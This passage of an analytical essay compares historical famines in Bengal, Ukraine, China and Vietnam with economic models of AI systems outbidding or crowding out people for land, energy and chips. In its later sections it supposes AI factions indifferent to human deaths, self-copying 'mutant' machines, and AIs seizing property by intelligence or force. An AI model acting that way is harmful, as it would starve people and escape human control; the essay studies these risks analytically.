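The official inquiry estimated that about 1.5 million people died, while Sen estimated around 3 million. Many victims died of malaria, cholera or smallpox, and deaths peaked in December 1943, after the worst of the hunger had passed.

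### Did Bengal have enough rice?

Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal had about 9% more food per head, counting rice and imported wheat, in the famine year of 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. In his account, farmers and traders held rice back because they expected its price to keep rising. Officials encouraged this by starting and abandoning three schemes to buy grain and then suddenly lifting wholesale price controls in March 1943.

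The economic historian Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, doubts that large hoards existed. The provincial government sent thousands of people to look for them in the summer of 1943. They found about 300,000 tons in the districts, less than two weeks' supply for the province, and the government regarded almost none of it as surplus. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 involved rice. If traders had held huge stocks, prices should also have collapsed when the next good harvest forced them to sell. But after allowing for inflation, rice was no cheaper in early 1944 than before the crisis.

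The economist Peter Bowbrick, a persistent critic of Sen, attacks the argument about war spending. *Professor Sen's explanations examined* points out that the cost of living rose at much the same rate in Bengal as elsewhere in India until the cyclone and the end of trade between provinces, so inflation alone can't explain why Bengal starved. Bowbrick also counts only about 350,000 war workers and dependants in the province. Even if they had all eaten twice as much as before, Bengal's total consumption would have risen by only about 0.6%.

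This is a serious problem for Sen. If there was plenty of rice and most of the population went hungry, someone else must have eaten or stored it. War workers were too few to have eaten it, and the searches found little stored rice. The harvest figures Sen relied on are also weak. The chairman of the official inquiry later admitted that its data were too inaccurate for a reliable estimate of the shortage. Even a normal crop gave a grown man less than 2,000 calories a day, so Bengal had little to spare.

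A shortage alone doesn't explain who died, though. The agriculture minister's most pessimistic forecast, in February 1943, put the crop about a quarter below what the province needed. If that much rice had been shared equally, everyone would have been dangerously hungry. Instead, Calcutta's workers ate while fishermen starved, which Sen's theory explains. Bengal probably had too little rice, and war spending helped determine who went without.

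Bowbrick's dispute with Sen also matters in practice, because a government that blames hoarders will try to frighten them instead of finding more food. According to *The Bengal Famine*, another critique on Bowbrick's website, officials released grain in Calcutta hoping that falling prices would panic speculators into selling.

### Why Britain didn't send more food

Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, asked the war cabinet for ships to carry grain on 31 July 1943. The cabinet offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Ceylon for instructions. In September the head of British forces in India argued that importing food was at least as important as importing munitions. The cabinet still refused to divert ships from planned military operations.

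Madhusree Mukerjee's *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) holds Winston Churchill largely responsible for the Bengal famine. Churchill despised Indians, and answered one of Amery's appeals by complaining that they were "breeding like rabbits". A review in The New York Review of Books accepts that he was the person least likely to rescue Bengal, but questions whether his failure to send food was a secret war against it.

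Ó Gráda calls the Bengal famine "the product of wartime priorities". Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that starving Bengalis mattered less to the war effort than starving Greeks. The cabinet wanted to use its ships against Germany and Japan and gave Bengali lives too little weight to change its plans. Churchill's contempt means this was not pure indifference, but it is still the closest example here to the claim about AI factions, because the cabinet used the ships to fight rivals.

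### Grain for Stalin's factories

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 happened in peacetime. Stalin's government wanted to industrialize quickly, and it used grain to feed factory towns and earn foreign currency. From late 1929 it forced peasants onto collective farms, which eased procurement, the state's compulsory taking or purchase of farm output. Bernstein notes in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* that meeting the grain quota, whatever the conditions, became the "first commandment" for rural officials.

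In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) use formerly secret records to work out how much grain the state left in Ukraine. The harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 16.8 million in 1931 and 9.1 million in 1932. The state took 7.7 million, 7.3 million and 4.2 million tons in those years, so its share rose from a third to almost half. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians each had about half a kilogram of grain a day, but they needed nearly 0.8. They would have had a kilogram if the state had taken nothing from the villages.

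The rest of the Soviet Union grew enough to feed itself without Ukrainian grain. Procurement also helped cause the bad harvest, because peasants who had too little food after the 1931 harvest ate grain they needed for seed. *Stalin's Famine*, a post on the history and politics blog Broadstreet, cites Naumenko's earlier finding that the weather doesn't predict where Ukraine's harvest fell. Within Ukraine, districts with more collective farms lost more people than similar districts with fewer.

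In January 1933 the Soviet government closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so that starving peasants could not leave. Its food aid to Ukraine in 1932 was about 15 grams per person per day. Estimates of the Soviet famine death toll range from 5 million to 10.8 million, and about 40% of the dead were in Ukraine.

### Did Stalin's government single out Ukrainians?

Markevich and colleagues find that, among provinces that grew the same amount of grain per head in 1932, more people died where more of the population was Ukrainian. They estimate that the death rate in an entirely Ukrainian province would have been 51 per thousand higher than in a province with no Ukrainians. The normal rate was about 21 per thousand. They also estimate that the state would have taken a larger share of the Ukrainian province's harvest, by 18 percentage points.

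Several comparisons make an innocent explanation less likely. The pattern also appears among Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus, but not among other minorities. It did not appear in the 1892 famine under the tsars, so some lasting feature of Ukrainian farming probably doesn't explain it. The government's 1928 plan already set higher procurement targets for Ukrainian areas than for other areas with the same production targets.

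Other historians think a terrible policy hit Ukraine hardest because it grew so much grain. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft emphasize the bad harvest of 1932 and find no bias against Ukrainians as such. Mark Tauger also stresses natural causes, and Stephen Kotkin notes that nobody has found direct evidence that Stalin intended to starve Ukrainians. Parts of Russia suffered just as badly, and between 1 and 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, most of them Kazakhs.

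The lack of a written order proves little, since officials could starve a village simply by enforcing its quota. Soviet records also don't give famine deaths by ethnicity, so Markevich and colleagues infer them from differences between places. They find strong evidence of bias but can't tell when the government decided to let people die. It may have planned to from the start, or it may have meant only to leave a disobedient population with less to spare, and then enforced the quotas anyway when the harvest failed.

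Ukrainians had resisted collective farming more than other peasants, and in August 1932 Stalin warned that the government could lose Ukraine. This suggests that the state was hostile to Ukrainians rather than indifferent. Markevich and colleagues calculate that famine deaths in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus would have been 77% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. The other 23% of deaths most resemble harm through indifference, but some of them may have involved hostility too. Stalin accused peasants in general of waging a "silent war" against the state, and officials seized other food from villages that missed their quotas.

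### China's Great Leap Forward

China's famine of 1959–61 is a better example of mass starvation without hostility towards the victims. The Communist Party had come to power with the support of the countryside, yet its rural strongholds, including the home provinces of top leaders, suffered heavily. Ethnicity made little difference to who died.

The famine began with the Great Leap Forward, a campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to produce more than Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union (Association for Asian Studies, *China's Great Leap Forward*). The government merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of peasants into steelmaking and construction. Local officials competed to exaggerate their harvests. According to *The Great Famine*, the party leadership announced a 1958 grain crop of 375 million tons, twice that of 1957, after the campaign had wrecked the statistical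 service that might have corrected the figure.

China's grain output fell by 15% in 1959 and by almost 16% in 1960. *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda, 2007) reports that the government still increased the towns' allocation by 14% in 1959, which left the villages with 23% less grain. China also kept exporting grain, and it imported very little until 1961. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to more than 30 million.

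Li and Yang (2005), in *The great leap forward*, attribute 61% of the collapse in grain output to two policies: moving labour and other resources from farming to industry, and taking too much grain. The harvest shrank because fewer people worked the fields, and the state then took so much of it that the remaining peasants were too hungry to work properly, which shrank the next harvest. Even a government that cared only about steel would have had reason to stop, because steelworkers also had to eat.

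The weather was also bad, but how bad is disputed. One weather index accounts for 72% of the shortfall in crop yields in 1960 and all of it in 1961. Yet the 1960 drought seems to have been milder than those of 1972 and 1997, neither of which led to famine. The index also measures yields rather than total output, so it leaves out unplanted fields. Even a poor harvest didn't force the government to send more grain to the towns.

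### Why fertile regions could lose more people

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that, during China's famine, rural death rates were higher where people grew more food per head. They blamed quotas that the government set in advance and couldn't adjust quickly. Suppose two regions each need 100 units of grain to live on, and planners take everything they expect above that. If planners expect 200 units from one region and 120 from the other, and both harvests are 10% smaller than expected, the first region is left with 80 units and the second with 88.

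| | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Harvest after a 20% shortfall | 160 | 96 |
| Left for the region | 60 | 76 |

The two regions have grown 256 units and need only 200, so nobody has to starve. But a 20% shortfall cuts the fertile region's harvest by 40 units and the poor region's by only 24. The planners still take the same amounts as before, so the fertile region ends up with less to eat.

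Planners kept quotas rigid partly because they couldn't tell a failed crop from a hidden one. Peasants had to hand over their surplus, so they gained nothing by growing or declaring it. If officials had cut the quota whenever a village reported a bad harvest, every village would have had reason to report one.

Ó Gráda's results suggest that rigid quotas don't fully explain the deaths. Across 24 provinces, he found that low income and large crop losses together accounted for about 44% of the variation in excess deaths, and that measures of procurement explained none of the rest. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about fertile regions, because a farming province with little industry can grow plenty of grain and still be poor. But the results suggest that poverty left some places much less able to survive a bad year.

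### Requisition under occupation in Vietnam

Compulsory rice deliveries and the disruption of war both contributed to famine in Vietnam under Japanese occupation. The French colonial administration, which Japan left in place until March 1945, made farmers sell rice at low fixed prices. The authorities also had some farmers grow jute and other industrial crops instead of food. Storms damaged the northern harvest in autumn 1944, and American bombing of railways and ships made it hard to bring rice from the south. Estimates of famine deaths in the north range from several hundred thousand to 2 million.

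In Saigon, meanwhile, power stations burned rice because they couldn't get coal from the north. The occupiers let this happen because they wanted electricity and rice was the fuel they had, whether or not they hated northern villagers.

### What these governments had in common

When food ran short, Stalin and Mao were slow to change their procurement targets, and Churchill's cabinet was slow to change its shipping plan. Stalin lowered his targets in 1932, but by too little to prevent famine. In each case, relieving hunger in the countryside conflicted with a goal that leaders could measure every month.

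Governments also suppressed bad news or received it late. At a party meeting in the summer of 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap, and Mao turned on him instead of changing the policy. China then denied the famine, which ruled out foreign aid. In Bengal, news of the cyclone took nearly two weeks to reach a senior minister, and censors hid the full extent of the damage until January 1943. In May the food minister asked newspapers to preach "sufficiency" because he thought talk of shortage would encourage hoarding.

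Sen argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press and elections force leaders to act. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess later found support for part of this argument in India, where states with more newspaper readers and more competitive elections gave more generous disaster relief. Bengal had newspapers and an elected assembly in 1943, but wartime censors restricted the press, and Bengalis could not vote out the British cabinet that controlled shipping.

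Most victims lived in villages and had little leverage over the government. A fisherman without a boat, for example, had nothing to withhold from it, whereas Calcutta's workers could stop making munitions and hungry Chinese townspeople could have gathered outside party offices.

### Where AI factions would differ

Most of the grain that these states took went to other people, such as factory workers, soldiers and foreign buyers. An AI faction would have no use for grain except perhaps as fuel, so it would be more likely to take the land, water or electricity that farmers need. The removal of Bengal's boats is therefore a closer parallel than the procurement of Ukraine's grain. The effects could also last longer. A government can cancel a quota before the next harvest, but farmers couldn't replant a field covered with solar panels until someone removed them.

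An AI faction would probably also know more than the Chinese planners, who believed the harvest was much larger than it was. With good satellites, it could estimate the crop in every field. That would make an accidental famine less likely, at least if the faction had any reason to avoid one. A fully indifferent faction would predict the number of deaths more accurately but would not try to prevent them.

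These famines are weak evidence about whether rivalry causes famine, because unchecked power was enough to cause them. The Soviet and Chinese governments starved people in peacetime, when no domestic rival could stop them from taking the grain. Both wanted to catch up with richer countries, but neither was in a contest it would have lost by leaving villagers enough to eat. Competing AI factions might each have less control over the countryside than Stalin did, and farmers might be able to play one against another.

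The aftermath of the famines is less reassuring, because harvests recovered despite the loss of many farm workers. The winter rice harvest at the end of 1943 made that year's crop the biggest in Bengal's history, although famine had killed huge numbers of farm labourers. In the Soviet Union, Markevich and colleagues find that the government sent extra tractors to areas where many Ukrainians had lived before the famine. The tractors seem to have made up for some of the lost workers. Grain production in those areas had recovered by 1936, but the rural population had still not recovered by 1939.

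## Could people be outbid for land, energy and food without any violence?

In Bengal in 1943, labourers starved because rice had become too expensive for them. AI factions might similarly outbid people for farmland and fuel, and they could compete entirely by buying land and electricity, without violence.

### Malthusian competition

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short. For example, if 100 families in a valley eat well, they have many children, who grow up to work the same fields. Each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. The population stops growing when a typical family gets only enough to survive and replace itself. A better plough makes everyone richer for a while, but then more children survive, and a few generations later people are as poor as before.

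The valley's land is a fixed factor, meaning that production needs it and nobody can increase its supply. In Malthusian competition, populations grow until the limited supply of the fixed factor keeps the typical member at subsistence level.

For about two centuries, rich countries have escaped the Malthusian trap, in which population growth keeps most people near subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that technology improved faster than population grew and that people chose to have smaller families. Machines might bring the trap back. A factory might double the number of robots in months, and the robot population wouldn't be held down by parents choosing to have fewer children and educate them better. Even if most AI factions chose to stay small, the ones that kept multiplying would eventually make up most of the machine population.

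### Korinek's model

In a 2018 talk to economists, Korinek (*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*) presented a model that treats people and machines alike. Both use part of what the economy produces, supply labour, and multiply when they get more than they need for upkeep. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek says in a Darden School of Business article, but the two serve the same economic function.

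The simplest version has only one product, which we can think of as a basket of food, fuel and spare parts. Output is

Y = Tᵃ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵃ

Here T is the amount of the fixed factor, such as land. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivity. Landowners receive a share a of output as rent, and workers of both kinds receive the rest as wages. Each person needs upkeep of sₕ and each machine needs sₘ. Machines can do anything people can, so the formula adds the two kinds of labour together.

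In a competitive market, a worker earns what one extra worker would add to output. One extra machine adds (1 − a)AₘY/(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ), and one extra person adds (1 − a)AₕY/(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ), so a person always earns Aₕ/Aₘ times as much as a machine.

Now suppose that machines own all the land and spend everything they receive on building more machines. They stop multiplying when output only just covers their upkeep, which means Y = sₘLₘ. If people supply only a tiny part of the labour by then, each machine earns (1 − a)sₘ in wages and gets the rest of its upkeep from rent. A person therefore earns

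(1 − a)Aₕsₘ/Aₘ.

Suppose a is 0.3, Aₕ and sₕ are both 1, and machines are ten times as productive as people per unit of upkeep. The human wage is then 0.7 × 1/10 = 0.07, or 7% of what a person needs to survive. If machines were a hundred times as productive, the wage would be 0.7% of what a person needs.

The wage formula doesn't include the amount of land, so discovering a new continent would raise wages only until machines had multiplied enough to fill it.

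In the general version, with many products, Korinek finds that if machines keep getting more productive, both the value of human labour and the number of people tend to zero. There are three exceptions:

- People keep command of resources, so that machines receive only their upkeep and people collect all the rent.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to produce the things people consume.
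- Human labour stays essential for making something that machines can't do without.

The third exception would disappear if machines could do every job. The second might last for a while. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that AI systems will at first need mainly things that matter little to most people, such as silicon, and that people will benefit from trading with them. They expect the systems to compete with people for land and energy as the systems multiply.

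The population in this model could shrink without famine. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people might decide they can't afford enough children to replace themselves, given the price of homes and schooling. We can't tell from the model's long-run result whether the population would shrink over two centuries because families are small or starve within two years. That depends on how fast prices rise compared with how fast people can adjust.

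### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

Some economists reply that people will always have useful work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would.

Suppose a robot can bake 100 loaves or make 100 circuit boards in a day, while a baker can bake ten loaves or make two circuit boards. The robot is better at both jobs, but the baker gives up five loaves to make a circuit board and the robot gives up only one. Both sides gain if they trade at two loaves per circuit board. The baker can get five boards for a day's baking instead of making two, and the robot's owner gets two loaves for each board instead of the one loaf the robot could have baked in that time.

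However, the baker still produces only ten loaves a day. Suppose flour and fuel cost the equivalent of three loaves, rent costs three, and the baker's family eats four. A data centre company then offers the landlord nine loaves a day for the site. The baker can't match this and loses the bakery, even though trading with robots was worthwhile until then. Comparative advantage ensures that people can gain from trade with what they have, but not that they can keep it or that it will be enough to live on.

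Barnett (2025) makes the same argument about wages in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Without machines that can do all the work people do, wages can't stay below subsistence level for long, because workers would die and employers would have to pay more to attract the survivors. With such machines, employers wouldn't need the survivors, so wages could fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

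### What happened to working horses

Horses had both a comparative advantage and upkeep costs, so their history is a useful test. The economist Wassily Leontief compared them with human workers in 1966. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that people several times predicted the end of the working horse too early. A horse can pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, but cheap transport led people to ship far more goods, and demand for horses held up. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and parcels still needed horses to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

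Tractors and lorries were different because they eventually did nearly all of the horse's jobs. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). By 1960 the country's horse population was 85% below its peak.

The LessWrong essay uses an example to show why comparative advantage didn't save horses. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or do five ton-miles of haulage, and a tractor can plough five acres or do 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who gives the horse one acre to plough frees the tractor for an extra ten ton-miles. But if those ten ton-miles bring in less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

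The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that the number of working horses in England fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million by 1924. He says there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it "did not pay for their feed".

Tractors did not, however, outbid horses for land. American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960, and Olmstead and Rhode report that the freed land was used to grow food and fibre for people. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Farmers replaced their horses even though feed was getting cheaper, probably because stables, vets and the farmer's own time were not getting cheaper too.

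The history of horses shows that the value of a worker's output can fall below the cost of the worker's upkeep. It doesn't show that machines will take the land that feeds workers, because tractors ran on oil, which took up little farmland. Machines that needed fields for solar panels would compete with people for farmland, so they would be worse for people than tractors were for horses.

Few of the unwanted horses were killed, at least at first. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, about 19,000 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. This fits the slow decline Korinek and Stiglitz describe, but the horses' survival depended on owners who, unlike an indifferent AI faction, cared about them.

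### Would wages fall once machines could do everything?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power. People can then earn at most the cost of the computing power that would replace them. If it costs $40 in computing power to do a day of a translator's work, nobody will pay the translator more than $40 for that day. Computing power keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't, so the share of national income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

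Yet average wages end up higher than they were before AI. Restrepo reasons that a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that is already efficient.

The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. A zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for the farmland and energy it needs. Barnett accounts for land and expects wages to fall below subsistence eventually. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that when the supply of something essential is fixed, real wages fall and its owners collect all the rent. Restrepo and the others therefore disagree mostly about how tight the limits on land and energy will be. Restrepo thinks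 AI would help expand the supply of both.

Barnett guessed in January 2025 that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Wages might rise first, because AI systems would also invent things that make workers more productive. But Barnett thinks invention must eventually slow. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Korinek, in the recorded talk *The economics of transformative AI*, also expects wages to rise until automation passes some threshold and then to collapse.

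Land matters much less to the economy today than it does in the example with a = 0.3. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income. With a share that low, wages in Korinek's formula fall very slowly as labour grows. For crowding alone to cut the wage to a tenth, the combined labour of people and machines would have to grow about 2,150-fold if a is 0.3, but 10²⁰-fold if a is 0.05.

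However, Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise from 5% towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, although that may take a long time. People without land could therefore do well for years before land became the main thing worth owning.

Cheap goods can also make land more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one product that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply. The rent on the fixed one rises exactly when automation reduces total spending on the cheap one. For example, suppose families used to spend $400 a month on clothes and gadgets and now spend $100. Each has $300 more to offer for a flat, but the number of flats hasn't changed, so rents go up. If clothes and gadgets became so appealing that families spent more on them in total, rents would fall.

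### The case for owners

The strongest reply to this pessimism is that the owners of scarce resources receive the rent. Restrepo notes that even if land and energy stayed scarce, the total of wages and returns to those resources would still rise, and that people own the resources just as they own their labour.

Korinek's model shows how much this matters. Take the same numbers as before, and suppose that the human population is as large as the land could just support without machines. People spend their rent on themselves, while machines spend theirs on multiplying. Solving the model gives these average incomes:

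| Share of the land people own | Average human income (subsistence = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.7 |
| 2% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 100% | 28 |

The machines leave landless people with 7% of what they need. If people owned all the land, they would have 28 times what they need with the same machines. They could survive by owning about 1.5% of the land, as long as they shared the rent equally and nobody took the land away. In this simple version, then, people need much less than the command of everything that Korinek's first exception seems to require.

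Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, are optimistic for this reason. They agree that full automation would probably make wages collapse, but expect most people to live well on investments, rents and government payments. They compare humanity's future with Qatar, where citizens are about 6% of the workforce and get a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. They calculate that if output and American tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

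Barnett and colleagues work for a company that wants to automate all labour as soon as possible, so they have an interest in making the result sound attractive. But readers don't have to trust them to accept the central point, because a much richer economy could afford to feed everyone who had a claim to its food.

### Who owns nothing?

Many people own no property that gives them such a claim. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half of American households own only 1% of the publicly traded shares that households hold.

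Poorer Americans who have wealth often hold much of it in a house, which may not help them much. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, neither of which a robot factory needs. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If machine industry made land scarce, the owner of that pasture would get far more of the rent than the owner of a flat in Kansas City.

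Barnett and colleagues admit that people with almost no capital might "perhaps even starve", but think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies. These democracies already spend 15 to 35% of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, and the share has risen for a century as they have grown richer.

That leaves out most of the world's population. Poor countries have mainly caught up with rich ones by putting cheap labour to better use, and full automation would stop them from catching up this way. A country with valuable minerals might still earn rent from them, but foreigners often own the mines. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's figure that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. A landless labourer in a poor country, whose government has little to tax, is in much greater danger than an American with no savings.

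### Would people keep what they own?

People could lose their land by selling it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI systems to offer more for land than other people would, because the systems could earn more from it. AI systems might also be more patient. A farmer who sold a field at ten times its old price could live very well for twenty years, but the farmer's grandchildren would have to rent land at the new prices. Trammell and Patel note that in an economy without wages, a family that spends its fortune has almost no way to earn it back. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that limiting such sales might be necessary.

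One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argued that people would end up with almost none of the world's capital even if they tried to invest wisely. Rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know sooner than people which kinds were worth buying. This is a greater threat to people who own shares in companies than to a family that keeps its wheat field and eats the wheat.

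Taxes could help people without property. Taxing land rent doesn't reduce the supply of land, so Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such a tax could compensate workers without discouraging production. But it can't raise more than the rent itself, which is still a small part of world income. Taxing machines and factories could raise more, but their owners would invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that if a low-tax and a high-tax country started with equal capital, the low-tax one would have twice as much after around a decade with a 5% return on capital, or after a year with a 100% return.

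A badly designed tax could even drive people off their land. If a government taxed a family's smallholding according to what a data centre would pay for the site, the family would have to sell unless it also received a share of the tax revenue.

Owners might also lose control of what their machines produce. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all production goes into making more machines, and human consumption falls to zero, without anyone being attacked or having property seized. This result depends on buyers being unable to spot the mutants, so good inspection could change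 it.

AI factions could also stop respecting people's property. In a later talk, Korinek (*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*) listed superior intelligence and brute force as ways for machines to gain resources outside the market. Korinek and Stiglitz compare people facing a far more intelligent AI system to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

An arms race would make taking people's land more tempting, because whatever goes to people as rent or food can't go into weapons. In the last row of the table, people receive about 30% of everything the economy produces. Korinek's model contains no weapons, so it leaves out this incentive. It does assume that machines put all their resources into multiplying, which rivalry would make more likely.

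## Which resources would run short first, and how large would machine industry have to grow?

In Korinek's model, people go hungry once there are so many machines that land becomes scarce. The world is nowhere near that point, but the computers that run AI already compete with other users for electricity and chips, and their growth has started to change some prices.

### What computing takes today

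Data centres are buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services. They used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the world's total, which the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. The research firm Gartner forecasts that servers designed for AI will use 31% of data centres' electricity in 2026, up from about a fifth in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. The IEA expects data centres as a whole to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

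Data centers use a larger share of electricity in places where they cluster. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts their share at about 4.5% in the United States in 2024 and more than 20% in Virginia. Individual sites are also growing quickly. The largest planned site, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2028, according to the research group Epoch AI (2026).

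The 14 largest listed data-centre operators will invest nearly $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025, as Arnold (2026) reports in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*. The 2026 total is about a quarter of what the world spent on armed forces in 2025.

Data centres take up very little land. If solar farms supplied all their electricity, the panels would cover about 5,500 square kilometres, equal to roughly 0.04% of the world's cropland. Their direct use of water is also small. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, less than American farmers withdraw for irrigation in four hours. The power stations that supplied them consumed about twelve times as much. A new data centre could still noticeably affect the water supply of a town in a dry valley, because water is expensive to move.

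People run all the companies behind this build-out, and the companies compete for customers, so their effect on prices is only a rough guide to the effect AI factions might have.

### Why a data centre can lower other people's bills

A large new customer can lower or raise the price of electricity, depending on how much new equipment is needed to supply it. Suppose a town's power lines and generators cost $50 million a year to own, and fuel costs $50 for each megawatt-hour (MWh). If the town uses a million MWh a year, the price has to be $100 per MWh to cover these costs. A data centre then buys another 250,000 MWh a year. If the existing equipment can supply it, the fixed cost is spread over more electricity and the price falls to $90. If the town has to spend an extra $30 million a year on new lines and generators, the price rises to $114.

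Watten and colleagues estimate that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut the average American household's electricity price by about 6%, because the savings from sharing fixed costs have so far outweighed the upward pressure on prices. Companies might have chosen places where power was already getting cheaper, so they compare states by the length of motorway that a 1947 plan gave them. The plan helps to predict where data centres were built, but today's electricity prices can't have influenced it. They warn that limits on building new supply could reverse the effect.

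Other studies find small increases. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) describes a study of American utilities from 2010 to 2024, which found the largest effect, 5.6%, at investor-owned utilities. Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026) describes a study of 385 data centres and 42 utilities by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They attribute only about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025 to data centres, or $1.70 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect on bills when it compared whole utility territories in the state.

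These estimated changes differ in direction, but all are modest. By comparison, the price of rice in Bolpur rose more than fivefold in the 17 months before May 1943.

Wholesale markets show more strain, because their prices respond faster to a shortage. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that data centres had raised American wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% by 2025, and by 15% in northern Virginia. The clearest example is PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states and holds auctions to pay power stations for being available in future years. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026) shows the auction price rising from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $325 for 2028–29, and a price cap kept it from going higher. Utility Dive reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes 46% of the $63.6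 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. A study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) finds that higher bills burden poorer rural households most.

### The shortage of memory chips

Memory chip prices have risen much more than electricity prices. Three companies make nearly all of the world's advanced memory, and they have shifted production towards the types that AI systems need. A basic laptop memory chip cost $27.50 in October 2026, more than double its price a year earlier and its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). A Hong Kong shopkeeper quoted in *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) used to sell 16 gigabytes of memory for HK$300–400 and now charges HK$1,500. Some customers wait, and others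 settle for a slower computer.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from this kind of memory rose 369% in a year while shipments rose only about 4%. So the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level, though part of that may reflect a shift towards more expensive types. Chipmakers couldn't make much more, because a new factory takes years to build. Samsung expects supply to stay tight through 2028.

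This is a clear case of crowding out, and it took only 1.7% of the world's electricity. The memory market shows that a product's price can multiply long before its buyers use up any of Earth's limited resources. People don't need laptops to survive, but prices could rise in the same way for water pumps or tractor parts if they needed the same factories as robots.

### How many doublings Earth has room for

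People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy, counting fuel for cars and heating as well as electricity. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth, according to Reflective Disequilibrium, the researcher Carl Shulman's blog. Clouds, ice and pale ground reflect about 30% of it, so Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 6,000 times what people use. Energy use would reach that level in fewer than 13 doublings. Solar panels would then have to catch all the sunlight, leaving none for crops.

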